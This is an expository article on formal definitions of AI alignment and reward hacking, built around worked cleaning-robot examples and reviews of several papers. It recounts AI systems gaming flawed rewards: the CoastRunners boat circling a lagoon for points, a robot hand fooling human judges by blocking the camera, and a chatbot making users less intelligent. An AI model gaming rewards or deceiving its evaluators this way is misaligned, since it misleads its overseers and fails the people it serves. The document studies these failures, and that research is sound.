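# Formal definitions of alignment, and why reward hacking has no agreed one

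## Rewards, policies and what a formal definition has to do

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what their designers or users want. Some researchers treat it mathematically, writing what people want as a function that scores behaviour and then defining exactly what it means for a system to be aligned with that function. Reward hacking is one way alignment fails, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure of success but doesn't do what people wanted. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of reward hacking, including one based on any conflict between two rankings and another based on results worse than a baseline, but none is generally accepted. Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

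### States, actions and return

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function R assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return of a policy is the expected total reward it collects. Later rewards are usually discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

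Suppose a cleaning robot has two actions. Gentle cleaning earns a reward of 6 and leaves the robot in working order. Hard cleaning earns 9 but burns out the motor, after which the robot earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 1/2, and the policy is to choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. The expected reward at the first step is 7.5. The robot has a 1/2 chance of surviving each step, and the discount halves the value again, so each step adds a quarter as much to the expected return as the step before. The expected return is therefore 7.5/(1 − 1/4) = 10.

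Counting visits leads to the same number. The discounted probabilities that the robot is in working order and cleans gently are 1/2 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/32 at the third, and they add up to 2/3. Hard cleaning has the same total, and another 2/3 falls on the steps at which the motor is dead. Weighting each reward by its count gives 2/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 0 = 10. In general, with F(s, a) for the count of action a in state s,

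J(π) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a),

where J(π) is the return and the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call these numbers visit counts. Multiplying them by 1 − γ makes them sum to 1, and the result is the occupancy measure: how often, with discounting, a policy visits each pair of state and action. The coin-tossing robot has an occupancy measure of one third for gentle cleaning, one third for hard cleaning and one third for standing idle, and its return on this scale is 5. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the normalised version. Papers differ on this, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attaches the name occupancy measure to the counts before normalisation. The choice changes the scale of the return but never the order in which it ranks policies.

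The formula matters because it separates behaviour from evaluation. The counts depend on the policy and the environment, while the reward function supplies only the weights, so one can score the same behaviour under another reward by changing the weights. Return is also linear in the counts. The coin-tossing policy's counts are one third those of "always gentle" plus two thirds those of "always hard", so its return is the same mixture of their returns: 1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 9 = 10. With finitely many states and actions, every policy's counts are a mixture of the counts of policies that never randomise.

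### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is a function that, by assumption, scores behaviour exactly as the designers or users would want. The proxy reward is the function that developers actually use in its place for training or scoring. Suppose the true rewards in the example are 6 for gentle cleaning and 9 for hard cleaning, but the robot's dirt sensor also counts dust that hard cleaning only throws into the air. The proxy reward is then 15 for hard cleaning and still 6 for gentle cleaning.

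| Policy | Visits: gentle | Visits: hard | Visits: burnt out | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Coin toss | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10 | 14 |
| Always hard | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Training on the proxy favours the policy that wrecks the motor at once, which is the worst of the three by the true reward.

We can fill in the column for true return here because the example stipulates it. This is rarely possible outside toy problems. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time against comfort and traffic law, and that several of these are hard to measure. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that a designer could in principle write down the right reward function, given enough time, and they model the designer as uncertain until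 then about which function it is. That is a substantial assumption about human preferences, but formal work on reward hacking needs some version of it, because without a true reward the proxy has nothing to diverge from.

For language models, developers often learn the proxy from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they first train a model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a reward model, a neural network that gives a score r(x, y) to answer y on prompt x. The fitting makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, assuming that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Only the difference in scores matters, and a lead of 2 points corresponds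 to a probability of about 88 percent. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual objective, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out, is the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Lambert says the optimisation needs such restraints because the reward signal in RLHF is "at best a proxy objective". Developers now also train on verifiable rewards, for instance by automatically checking the answer to a mathematics problem, but a checker can also be a proxy.

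A policy can fool human judges just as it can fool a dirt sensor. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. Training on their judgements produced a policy that placed the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only angle the judges could see.

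### The boat race and the 2016 description

Much later work draws on the description of reward hacking by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes objective functions that let an agent get the top score by a shortcut that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. The paper presents reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward.

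The description covered a lot of ground from the start. Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of the problem:

- sensors that show only part of what matters;
- bugs, which grow likelier as systems grow more complicated;
- learned reward functions that give absurdly high scores to odd inputs;
- measures that stop tracking success under strong optimisation;
- feedback loops that amplify one part of the objective;
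- physical tampering with whatever computes the reward.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treats side effects as a separate problem from reward hacking. It puts a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving a box in a different category from a robot that closes its eyes. Yet in terms of true and proxy reward the two look alike, since each proxy leaves out something that people care about. A formal definition has to either count the vase case as reward hacking or exclude it, and the paper offers little help in deciding which.

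The best-known example came later the same year, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported on an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. The post described a misspecified reward function, and Skalse and colleagues later cited the race as a case of reward hacking.

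DeepMind (2020) explained the result as a failure of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps as well as for the final outcome. Shaping can change which policy is optimal, but it does not if the added rewards are potential-based. This means roughly that each state has a fixed score and the agent gains or loses the difference as it moves, so a round trip adds nothing (discounting aside). The targets in CoastRunners, however, gave points again on every lap. Dharna and colleagues add that the same points system would probably not have led to endless circling on a track without the lagoon. On this view, the fault lay in the combination of reward and environment, and inspecting the reward function alone would not have revealed it.

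Many writers treat cases like this as instances of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Amodei and colleagues illustrated it with a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies. Ordinarily the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, but once using bleach earns reward, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The law is a good slogan, but it does not specify how far a measure must fail, or under how much optimisation, before the failure counts.

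### Three tests for a definition

A slogan can be turned into mathematics in more than one way, so we need criteria for comparing the versions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, other things being equal, simple. Each of these is a matter of degree. Three tests adapted from his list are enough to judge definitions of reward hacking.

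A definition passes the test of coverage if it includes the clear cases and excludes the clear non-cases. It should include the boat in the lagoon but not a robot that cleans badly because its training has only just begun. A definition is checkable if someone could find out whether it applies to a given system. This goes beyond Carnap's exactness, because an exact formula can still contain a quantity that nobody can measure. A definition is fruitful if it supports useful theorems, such as a guarantee that a certain way of training cannot produce hacking.

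No proof can settle whether a formal definition is the right one, because the intuitive concept it is meant to capture is not mathematical. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) describes two kinds of argument that come close. One can show that separate attempts to formalise a concept are equivalent, or one can agree in advance on the properties that any formalisation should have and show that only one candidate has them all. The first kind of argument supports Turing's definition of an effective procedure, a calculation that a person could carry out by fixed rules, because several independent models of computation proved equivalent to his. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats that success as rare; more often a formal definition sharpens one use of a word at the expense of others. In Carnap's work on scientific confirmation,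 for example, "the evidence confirms the theory" can mean that the theory is probable given the evidence, or that the evidence has made it more probable than before. Both readings have exact definitions, and confusing them leads to paradox.

A definition can pass one test and fail another. The 2016 description covers the central cases, but it leaves "the spirit of the designer's intent" to the reader's judgement, and it is hard to see what theorem could start from it. Reward hacking could instead be defined as any case where training on a proxy yields less than the best achievable true return. This definition is exact, and theorists often measure performance against the optimum. But it would count the coin-tossing robot, with its 10 out of 12, as a case of reward hacking, however well that robot served its owner. Marklund and colleagues object to using the optimum as a yardstick for much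 the same reason, since performance can fall short of it and still be beneficial.

Hacking could instead be defined as any case where optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. This covers the worn-out motor and the bleach in the drain. Laidlaw and colleagues give a counterexample in which the "proxy" is the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising it lowers the true reward, but arguably this isn't hacking, because the function was never a reasonable proxy. They conclude that a good definition has to distinguish reasonable proxies from unrelated functions and set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Each addition improves the definition's coverage but gives the person applying it something more to choose or measure.

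Whether one can check for reward hacking also depends on where one applies the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which the true reward is the negative of total commute time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. The simulator can compute both, so one can calculate whether hacking has occurred. No one can write down the true reward for a chatbot that answers questions from the public, so the same definition and theorems provide no direct way to find out.

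## Formal definitions of alignment

A formal definition of alignment states a relation between an AI system and something that represents what people want. Researchers have proposed at least five such relations. They are not equivalent, and none is generally accepted. Each applies to a different kind of object: a policy, a reward function, a pair of strategies, a rule of conduct, or the beliefs of a group.

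For example, a policy earns a reward of 1 in 99 percent of its runs. In the other 1 percent, it earns 0 and produces an outcome that people find unacceptable. Another available policy earns 1 every time. Formal definitions of alignment differ on whether the first policy is aligned.

### Closeness to the best policy

One answer depends on how far the policy falls short of the best one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, assume that a human has a reward function R and that R settles what counts as good behaviour. Let V^π(s) be the return of policy π under R when it starts from state s, and let V*(s) be the highest return that any policy could achieve from there. The policy is ε-value aligned in an environment if and only if

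V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. The coin-tossing cleaning robot falls 2 short of the best return, and the one that wrecks its motor falls 3 short. At ε = 2 only the first is aligned, and at ε = 3 both are. The definition does not specify ε, so someone has to choose it.

The condition covers every state, including those in which the system rarely starts. A car that drives well in ordinary traffic but badly on ice can have a high average return and still fail the condition.

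The 99 percent policy has an expected reward of 0.99, and the optimum is 1. The gap is 0.01, so the policy is aligned for any tolerance of 0.01 or more, including 0.05.

Brown and colleagues wanted a definition that would support a kind of driving test for robots. They look for the smallest set of questions that limits the probability of passing a policy outside the tolerance to one small value, and the probability of failing a policy within it to another. The task is easier if the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks actions that are optimal under some reward function R′ of its own. Such a robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. It is not enough for the human's favourite policy to be optimal under R′, because a robot whose reward is zero everywhere would also meet that condition. Every policy is optimal for that robot, so it might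 do anything.

Brown and colleagues use this definition to prove that, if the robot's reward is a weighted sum of features that the human also uses, an efficient exact test of alignment exists when the tester can ask for the weights, the rewards, the values of states or the robot's preferences between courses of action. If the tester can only ask which action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible. If the tester can design the test environments, two are enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments.

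### Acceptable and unacceptable outcomes

A gap in expected reward can hide a rare disaster. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, use a yes-or-no judgement instead. Their alignment verifier is a function R_a that takes a whole sequence of states and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. A probability distribution P over sequences is δ-aligned if

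P[R_a = 1] ≥ 1 − δ.

A reward function is an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum produces a δ-aligned distribution. This is a property of the reward, and a single policy within that range that fails to produce such a distribution is enough to violate it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a fleet of robot taxis rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping close to the legal speed. The cars all stop, and once the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive along the motorway empty. They score almost perfectly because the reward doesn't include carrying passengers.

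Suppose the verifier tolerates failure in 0.1 percent of runs, so δ = 0.001. The 99 percent policy fails in 1 percent of runs, so its distribution is not δ-aligned, even though the policy is within 0.05 of the optimum. The reward function is therefore not a (0.05, 0.001)-aligned objective. Conversely, a policy that always earns 0.9 and never produces an unacceptable outcome satisfies the verifier but is 0.1 below the optimum.

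One can reconcile the two definitions by penalizing failure heavily. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that subtracting a large enough constant c whenever the verifier returns 0 will align almost any reward function. In the example, a policy that fails with probability p then has an expected reward of 1 − p(1 + c), if all its other runs earn 1. It stays within 0.05 of the optimum only if p ≤ 0.05/(1 + c), so a penalty of 49 lowers the tolerated failure rate to 0.001. But this requires a verifier that a computer can run, and they also note that people often have only an intuitive sense of what it should accept.

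They object mainly that the definition covers too much. Robot taxis could work as intended and still put professional drivers out of work, which might lead to social unrest. The verifier would then return 0, though any labour-saving technology could have caused the same unrest. They therefore propose a narrower notion, the non-strategic learner, which trains in a simulator and produces a policy whose distribution is δ-aligned inside the simulator. Unrest no longer counts if the simulator has no labour market. They prove that ordinary learning from a fixed set of data is non-strategic, because in their model a prediction never affects which examples come next. The proof is sound, but it depends on leaving out what happens after deployment. For example, they class binge-watching caused by film recommendations as a later side effect, though many people would want a definition of alignment to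 include it.

The narrower notion can be checked in principle. If a person watches ln(1/ν)/δ simulated runs and finds them all acceptable, a policy with a failure rate above δ had a probability of at most ν of passing this check. For δ = 0.001 and ν = 0.05, that means about 3,000 runs. The calculation assumes that the person can recognise an unacceptable run. In another example, a chatbot trained to make people happy learns that less intelligent people are happier and gradually steers its users towards being less intelligent. If the simulator does not track intelligence explicitly, a person reviewing the conversations would see only contented users.

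### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Both definitions so far treat the human as a fixed standard outside the model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the human a player. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually on the assumption that the behaviour is close to optimal. In the cooperative version (CIRL), a human and a robot play a game with the components

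⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of states, A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of the next state after both act. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward when the parameter is θ. The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from the distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both act and receive the same reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total discounted reward.

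The robot has no competing aim in this game, so whatever goes wrong comes from its ignorance of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with economics, where an employee has his own desires. They prove that the optimal pair of policies need depend only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, and that one can find it by solving a single-agent decision problem with partly hidden information. Such problems are still hard, but much easier than general cooperative games.

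They also show that a human should not always behave like an expert. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who maximises the value of her own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below one half, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth 0.02 less, but a robot that interprets this to mean she is nearly indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50.

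Under CIRL's definition of the alignment problem, an optimal solution is only the best that the human and robot can do on average over P₀. If the human had no chance to act first, the robot's best choice would be 50 of each. A human who cared only about paperclips would then get 50 instead of a possible 90, so the robot would be 40 short of the optimum by Brown and colleagues' measure. Whether the 99 percent policy is optimal also depends on what the robot knows. It cannot be optimal if the robot knows that the other policy always earns 1, but it can be if the robot cannot tell which of the two is safer.

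### Rules that change what happens

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, assess norms, which are rules about what a system may do. A norm changes which transitions between states can occur. For each value, such as safety, they assume a function that gives a number between −1 and 1 to every pair of states, according to how much a given person prefers one to the other. The degree of alignment of norm n with value v for person α is

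D = (1/|P|) Σ_p (1/|p|) Σ_d pref(s_d, s_{d+1}),

where P is the set of paths possible under the norm, |p| is the number of transitions in path p, and pref is positive when the move from s_d to s_{d+1} is an improvement. In words, the formula averages the changes along each path and then averages over paths.

In Barez and Torr's driving example, a car that always drives slowly stays in the safe state, so nothing changes and its degree of alignment with safety is 0. A car that drives fast when it is safe to do so can move from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and from unsafe to an accident, a change of −0.4. They put the average over its four possible paths at about −0.22. The slow norm is therefore better aligned with safety, though the fast one might be better aligned with efficiency. This compares the norms but does not set a threshold for being aligned.

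The formula treats all paths as equally likely, a simplification that Barez and Torr acknowledge. This badly distorts the 99 percent example. If success counts as a change of +1 and failure as −1, the two paths give a degree of alignment of 0, the same as for a policy that fails half the time. Weighting the paths by their probabilities gives 0.98 instead, but it brings back the original difficulty, because a rare disaster barely affects the average.

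### Agreement, and how much it costs

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, starts from a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Two perfectly rational agents who share a prior, meaning the same initial probabilities, must end up agreeing. Nayebi drops the shared prior and asks how much communication agreement would take. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective f_j assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state in a finite set. The agents exchange messages and rule out states until, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

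Pr( |E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε_j ) > 1 − δ_j,

where E_i[f_j] is agent i's expectation of the objective, given its own prior and everything it has learned.

This criterion is a condition on beliefs. Suppose the objective is the reward in the 99 percent example. A human who knows about the failures expects 0.99, while an AI system that wrongly thinks the policy never fails expects 1, so they agree within a tolerance of 0.05. If the AI system learns the true failure rate, they agree perfectly, but the policy is no safer than before. Nayebi connects the criterion to behaviour by noting that an objective can also indicate which action is best. One could also use a verifier as the objective and set a tight tolerance, which would expose the AI system's mistake.

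Nayebi proves several lower bounds on the resources agents need to reach agreement. In the table, D is the number of states in the smallest task, ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are, and Ω means that the resources needed grow at least in proportion to the expression that follows.

| Communication allowed | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any method | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits |
| Methods that leave the agents' beliefs at most a fixed fraction of ν apart | Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits |
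| Methods that first build a shared prior, with each bit shifting likelihoods by a limited factor | Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) bits |
| Methods in which agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling | Ω(1/ν) samples, which can be exponential in D |

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves the first bound by giving each agent a private number and making the objective proportional to the sum. Learning another agent's number accurately enough takes about log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi then multiplies by M and by the number of pairs of agents, which produces the N². Multiplying by pairs seems to make the bound too high, because one message can serve many pairs. The agents could all send rounded numbers to a single agent, who would add them up and send back the total, so communication would grow roughly as N log(N/ε). The growth with M does not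 depend on this step, and it matters more for Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should settle on a small set of objectives (he proposes one in separate work).

For two agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, the bound comes to under 3,000 bits, ignoring the constant factor, which is about as much information as a few sentences of text. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own. The bounds are also worst-case results. They show that some objectives and priors require this many bits, but not whether human values are among them.

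The number of states is a more serious obstacle. Nayebi gives a method by which ideally rational agents always reach agreement, but the resources it needs grow in proportion to the number of states, D, and a task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states. His guarantee is far worse for agents with limited computing power. Even for two agents with a common prior, one task and very loose tolerances, the upper limit is about 10^(10^13) steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. That limit applies only to his method, and a better method might need far fewer steps.

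Nayebi concludes from the bound on sampling that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Two agents whose beliefs differ only about a state with probability ν need about 1/ν samples to come across it. Nayebi constructs cases in which ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. With D = 50, e^D is about 5 × 10^21. Rare states with severe losses will therefore go unexamined, so he recommends concentrating oversight on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety. He uses the bound in the third row to extend the claim to agents with unlimited computing power.

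The recommendation is sensible, but the mathematics does not fully support the claim. None of these propositions involves a proxy reward or a policy trained on one. Overlooking a state with probability ν changes the expected value of an objective between 0 and 1 by at most ν, which is negligible as long as the state stays rare. To derive reward hacking, one must also assume that the proxy overrates the overlooked state and that training makes the system seek it out, which may well happen. The result supports the weaker conclusion that a feasible amount of sampling cannot rule out reward hacking in a large enough state space.

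Nayebi anticipates the complaint that people are not ideally rational and do not communicate perfectly. He replies that the model is a best case, so whatever is hard in it will be at least as hard in practice. This reply is fair for the lower bounds, provided that the objectives resemble the difficult ones in the proofs.

### Values as an undefined symbol

All five definitions are precise, and in each of them human values appear as a symbol that the definition leaves open.

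| Source | What it evaluates | What stands for human values |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | A policy | A reward function R |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | A reward function | A verifier R_a |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A pair of policies | A parameter θ with a known prior |
| Barez and Torr | A norm | A preference function over pairs of states |
| Nayebi | The beliefs of a group | Objectives f₁, …, f_M |

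The mathematics does not require R to represent humane values. If R rewarded wrecking motors, a robot that immediately burnt out its motor would be exactly value aligned, and every theorem would still hold. Critics can fairly say that the definitions assume the hard part, which is that R represents humane values. Whether alignment is easier to define than reward hacking depends partly on how much of this one is willing to assume.

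One reply is that the assumption is deliberate. Nayebi calls his notion of safety "relative" because it requires the AI system to agree with the human whatever the human prefers. Researchers can then prove what follows from any given set of values without first settling ethical questions. Another reply is that nobody has to write the human's objective down. Brown and colleagues also consider people who cannot state their reward function but can say which of two outcomes they prefer, and Nayebi's agents with limited computing power can evaluate an objective without having a description of it.

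But people's choices are only evidence about their values, and observers can misread them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes she understands what the lane is for might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. In the paper's simulations, some travellers did not realise that they could walk through certain gaps, so they settled for a less attractive destination. A program that inferred only rewards inferred with confidence that they preferred that destination. A program that also inferred how the travellers understood the map got their preference right, as 100 human participants generally did. The paper also bounds the resulting loss at γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, multiplied by the mismatch between the real environment and the one the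 person has in mind. At γ = 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90. R could still be the right standard for defining alignment, but these results show that finding R requires a correct model of what people believe as well as a record of what they do.

### Changing values and conflicting people

A single fixed symbol is also a questionable way to represent values that change. In CIRL, θ stays the same throughout the game. Barez and Torr admit that norms and individual values keep evolving and that their formalism cannot track these changes. The symbol could be allowed to vary with time, but then someone must decide which version counts when the system itself causes the change. The chatbot that makes its users happier and less intelligent may pass if their later values are the standard, because they are content. If their earlier values are the standard, it fails, but so might a teacher whose students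 come to want something different from life. It seems that a definition would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, and none of these five does.

Disagreement between people raises a similar difficulty. CIRL has one human, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending it in future work to groups with competing objectives. Barez and Torr average preferences across people, so a change that one person strongly favours and another strongly opposes scores 0, the same as one that nobody cares about. They accept that the choice between utilitarian and egalitarian aggregation could change the result. Nayebi's framework allows any number of people, but they all estimate the same function f_j. They can disagree about the state of the world, and communication can resolve that. Two people who know all the facts and want different things do not fit the framework unless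 the modeller treats what they want as another uncertain fact.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the usual definition of alignment leaves the problem underdetermined because it does not specify whose values count. He borrows from the economics of delegation, in which a principal, such as an employer, entrusts a task to an agent. On his structural account, an alignment problem can arise whenever the AI system's objective differs from the principal's true objective or the two have unequal information. A system with a perfect objective can therefore still cause problems if nobody can monitor what it does. He adds a dimension for the people involved, from the company that builds a system to those who live with its effects. In predictive policing, for example, developers train systems on biased arrest records,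 and the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct them.

This account covers cases that the formulas miss, especially conflicts over whose interests a system serves, but it is much less exact. Almost any delegation involves unequal information, so the account shows where problems may occur but not whether a given system has one. It also refers to the principal's "true objective", which it leaves as undefined as Brown and colleagues leave R.

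Instead of asking whether a system is aligned, LaCroix would ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. The formal definitions can express part of this. The tolerances ε and δ specify how much is enough, and the choice of reward or verifier settles for whom, but the mathematics does not determine the tolerances or that choice. A taxi company and a road safety regulator could accept the same verifier but want values of δ that differ by a factor of a hundred.

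## Reward hacking as any conflict of ranking

One way to define when a system is aligned enough is to limit how far its policy may fall short of the best one. Skalse and colleagues suggest a condition on reward functions instead. A proxy is good enough if making a policy better by the proxy can never make it worse by the true reward. When this condition fails, they call the two reward functions hackable, and they present this as the first formal definition of reward hacking.

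### One reversal is enough

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the returns of policy π under reward functions R₁ and R₂. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so there is no conflict if one function ranks π′ higher and the other ranks the two policies equally. The robot with the fragile motor is a clear case of conflict, because the proxy ranks always cleaning hard above always cleaning gently and the true reward reverses that order.

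Skalse and colleagues left training out of the definition because deep reinforcement learning is erratic and often ends at policies that are far from optimal. They preferred to assume nothing about which policies it passes through, so an unhackable proxy would be safe regardless of how training went.

Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, ties included, so they never conflict. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. It can't conflict with any other reward function because it ranks no policy above another. A designer would like something in between, a proxy that leaves out part of what people care about but is still safe to optimise.

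### Cleaning three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function is a list of three numbers, one for each room in that order, and the true reward is [1, 1, 1].

Suppose the designer forgets the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot makes fixed choices of rooms. If the proxy ranks one set of rooms strictly above another, the higher-ranked set scores at least one point more for the attic and bedroom. The other set can make up at most one point from the kitchen, so its true reward can equal that of the higher-ranked set but not exceed it. If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the proxy is [1, 0, 0], which ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms. The true reward ranks cleaning the two rooms higher, so this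 proxy is hackable.

Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the true rewards are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a designer can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one that remains. They found no simple rule that covers every case without comparing the possible sets of rooms. The number of pairs of sets to compare grows from 28 with three rooms to about 550 billion with 20.

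Now let the robot choose at random.

| Policy | True [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Kitchen always, attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |

"Attic only" scores higher than the policy in the last row on the proxy (1 to 0.5) but lower on the true reward (1 to 1.5), so the proxy that was safe for fixed choices is now hackable.

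The reversal comes from two ties. "Attic only" ties with "attic and kitchen" on the proxy and with "kitchen only" on the true reward. Any mixture of the other two policies therefore scores lower than "attic only" on the proxy and higher on the true reward. The other safe example also stops being safe once random choice is allowed. With true rewards of [1, 1.5, 2] and a proxy that gives 1 for every room, cleaning only the kitchen 90 percent of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Cleaning only the bedroom every time scores 1 and 1.5, which is higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

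### Why partial proxies fail

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. By their Theorem 1, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent. A set of policies is open if one can change any policy in it slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set, so the theorem applies to the set of all policies. The robot's only unhackable proxies are therefore those that give the same positive reward for every room, such as [2, 2, 2], and the trivial proxy [0, 0, 0].

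The robot example also illustrates the proof. Each policy is a point in a cube whose three coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning each room, and the fixed choices are the corners. Return is linear in these probabilities, so the policies with the same true return as a given policy lie on a plane through it, and so do the policies with the same proxy return. If the two planes differ, they cross and divide the space around the policy into four wedges. In one wedge, the true return is higher than the given policy's and the proxy return is lower.

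For example, suppose a policy cleans each room half the time. Raising the probability for the kitchen by 0.2 and lowering the one for the attic by 0.1 increases the true return from 1.5 to 1.6 but reduces the return on the proxy [1, 1, 0] from 1 to 0.9. Such a change is impossible only if the two planes coincide and both returns rise on the same side. Because the returns are linear, agreement around one policy then extends to all of them. A set that contains only the corners can avoid the conflict, because the wedge may not contain a corner.

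The general proof replaces the cube with the space of visit counts. It shows that the visit counts of slightly changed policies fill a whole region of that space, so some available policy lies in each wedge. This works because visit counts determine any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Dividing the count for an action in a state by the total count for that state gives the action's probability.

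A shorter argument works for policies with memory, which can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Any other policy has the same true return as a mixture that plays the best policy with some probability α and the worst one otherwise, and the same proxy return as a similar mixture with probability β. If α and β differ, a mixture with a probability halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other.

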